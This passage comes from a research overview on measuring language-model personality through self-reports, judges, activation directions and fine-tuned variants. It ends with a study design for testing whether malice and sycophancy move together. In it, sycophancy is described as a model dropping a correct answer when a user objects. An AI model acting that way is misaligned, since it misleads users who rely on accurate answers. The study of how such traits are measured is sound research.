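For responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts and engages, self-reports agreed much better with ratings from judge models than with ratings from people. Checking the questionnaire only against judge models would have suggested that it works for this trait. The difference is significant (*p* = 0.04), but Contreras did not correct for multiple tests. The difference could mean that language models share a concept of a good assistant that affects both how they describe themselves and how they grade others. This is a reason for a study of variants to have people rate at least some of the answers.

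Results may also differ between questionnaire formats. Contreras also wrote items that offer a choice of actions in a scenario. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on agree–disagree items about the same tendencies (mean correlation −0.07).

The two kinds of measurement can agree better than this. In *ActTraitBench* (2026), decisions in short scenarios correlated at 0.38 to 0.56 with questionnaire scores for the same Big Five traits (N = 94). Some different traits were also correlated, but human questionnaire answers showed similar correlations, including −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism. A correlation between different traits may therefore reflect a real relation between them rather than a poor test.

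### Separate directions for saying and doing

A direction built from descriptions of a trait may be a better measure of how a model describes itself than of how it behaves. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers built directions for risk-taking in nine ways, added each to the activations, and measured the effect on two questionnaires and two gambling games. In the games, the model chose how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, with a growing risk of losing its winnings.

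They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range produced by random directions:

| Source of the direction | Cases with an effect on self-report | Cases with an effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or Big Five profiles | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 |

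One of the description-based methods follows Chen and colleagues' procedure for persona vectors, including averaging over the model's own responses. It too changed what the models said about risk but not how they played.

Directions from game instructions seemed to affect both self-report and behaviour, but they kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities. Among the remaining directions, those that moved behaviour were close to orthogonal to those that moved self-report. The behaviour directions kept 92–102% of their effect when the researchers removed the components they shared with the self-report directions, and the same held in reverse.

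Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the texts used to build a direction may share features with questionnaire items even when they share no wording. If so, a persona vector and a questionnaire could agree because both reflect how the model talks about a trait. A judge who grades conversation might also be measuring how the model talks, since a model can sound reckless without acting recklessly. But the directions that changed behaviour don't seem to measure a general trait either. A direction built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other game, so it may represent how to play the first. The study also covers only one trait.

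### How a probe can exaggerate correlations between traits

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared whole patterns of correlation from written answers with those from activations. They used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires covering 16 traits and states, such as empathy, loneliness and life satisfaction. They gave each of 14 models a student's answers to one questionnaire, had it predict the answers to the others, and correlated the predicted scores across students.

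For nine of the models, they also used a regression to predict the answers from the activations. They then compared the strength of both sets of correlations with that of the correlations among the students, where 1 means equally strong and 1.5 means 50% stronger. Correlations among the written answers ranged from 0.52 in the smallest Qwen model to 1.53 in the largest, whereas those among the activation-based predictions ranged only from 1.38 to 1.77.

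A test on synthetic data showed that the regression itself inflates correlations between traits, so the activation scores can't by themselves show that small models represent relations between traits but fail to express them. In an extreme case, the activations might contain only one usable signal, related to both loneliness and life satisfaction. The regression would then have to predict both traits from that signal, and the two predictions would correlate perfectly, however weak the real relation. After an approximate correction for this inflation, models with stronger relations between traits in their activations still tended to show stronger relations in their behaviour (a correlation of 0.88 across the nine models).

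By contrast, the cosines between the directions for the 16 traits matched the human correlations fairly well in Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct (0.66) but hardly at all in its base version (0.13). Yet the base version's written answers also reproduced strong correlations, at 1.28 against 1.53. So a lack of overlap between directions is poor evidence that a model treats two traits as unrelated. These models were predicting how particular students would answer, so the study provides little evidence about the models' own traits.

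### A draft study of 134 variants

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026) comes closest to the dataset that a study of co-movement needs. It is a draft dated 8 September, with some experiments still marked as pending. The paper fine-tuned 134 variants of Qwen3.5-4B, each towards one personality adjective, and measured how similar the weight changes were for every pair of traits. It then prompted the original model with the same traits and measured how similar the resulting activations were. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.70.

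Some of the apparent agreement between these very different methods may come from a shared source. For each trait, the same written description was used to produce the training data and to prompt the model. If the descriptions of two traits contain similar sentences, the traits will look related in both the weights and the activations. The paper acknowledges that independent descriptions would be a stronger test.

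However, the structure doesn't come from fine-tuning alone. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half of each variant's training pairs made it disappear.

They also gave all the variants a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The base model agreed with almost every item, and a variant's tendency to agree correlated with its neuroticism score at 0.72. The questionnaire distinguished variants trained towards opposite ends of a trait for only two of the five traits, while a test with 1,600 scenario questions did so for all five. The scenario test's agreeableness score correlated at 0.82 with a factor for warmth in the weight changes. The draft doesn't give the correlations between non-matching scores and factors, which would show whether this relation is specific to warmth.

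The draft's steering results need more caution because an error halved the intended steering strengths, as the companion page *Steering, judging and the ceiling on both* reports. *Persona Cartography*, the published work that the draft builds on, has only ten variants, but they too changed their intended trait most and other traits less. It measured these variants with both a judge and multiple-choice tests, so it is a small precedent for using several methods on the same variants.

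### A design for fine-tuned variants

A study of malice and sycophancy should include at least two more traits. Campbell and Fiske recommend adding traits one expects to be unrelated, and imagination might be a suitable one. Verbosity is also worth including, because a link between malice and sycophancy means less if both correlate just as strongly with answer length.

Three methods are enough if they share as little as possible:

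| Method | What to measure | How to keep it independent |
|---|---|---|
| Activation scores | Activations on neutral prompts, scored along fixed directions from the base model | Don't use the judge to filter the responses that define the directions |
| Judged behaviour | Answers to open-ended questions | Have different people write the questions, and check some of the judge's scores against human ratings |
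| Choices | How often a variant drops a correct answer when a user objects, or picks an option that harms someone | Count the choices without a judge, and vary the order of the options |

The people who write the contrasting prompts and those who write the behavioural tests should work separately, using a shared one-sentence definition of each trait. A second set of contrasting prompts would show how reliable the directions are, but wouldn't count as a fourth method. A questionnaire with half its items reversed could be a fourth method if the researcher treats it as a measure of how the model describes itself.

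The judge should score one trait at a time. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, observers rated people's popularity and expansiveness in the same task, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.84. When the scores came from separate tasks, the correlation was 0.47.

All the variants should come from one base model, with the same fine-tuning method and a different dataset for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of $r$ at the 5% level, the researcher needs about

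$$n=3+\left(\frac{2.8}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2$$

variants. For a correlation of 0.4, this gives 47, in line with Contreras's estimate of about 50 models. But a crossed correlation is weaker than the correlation between the traits. If the traits correlate at 0.6 and the same-trait correlations are 0.5, the expected crossed correlation is 0.3, which requires 85 variants. Raising the same-trait correlations to 0.7 reduces this to 43, so improving the measures may be cheaper than training more models. These figures are for one pair of traits chosen in advance, and testing every pair would require more.

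Each dataset should also have a matched harmless counterpart, whose scores the researcher subtracts before computing the matrix. With 85 datasets, this requires 170 training runs. That is probably feasible with a small model, since the draft study had 134 variants. If 170 runs are too many, the researcher can make counterparts for only some of the datasets and check whether malice and sycophancy correlate as strongly among the harmless variants as among the others.

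| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Same-trait correlations near zero | The methods don't measure the same trait, so the study can't settle the question |
| Same-trait correlations high, crossed correlations near zero | Any correlation within a method comes from the measurement |
| Crossed correlations high only where one score comes from activations | The directions overlap |
| All crossed correlations high, but no higher than among harmless variants | Fine-tuning in general moves both traits |
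| All crossed correlations high after subtracting the harmless counterparts | The traits change together, because of either the data or a link in the model |

Only the last result would justify the expense of the blocking test.

Crossed correlations near zero would count against entanglement if the same-trait correlations are high and the variants differ widely in both malice and sycophancy. The researcher should decide in advance how close to zero the crossed correlations must be. With 85 variants, a crossed correlation of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.21. If the same-trait correlations are 0.5, this interval still allows a correlation of up to about 0.4 between the traits themselves. Opposite effects of the two traits on each other could also cancel out, which is worth checking by steering along each direction.
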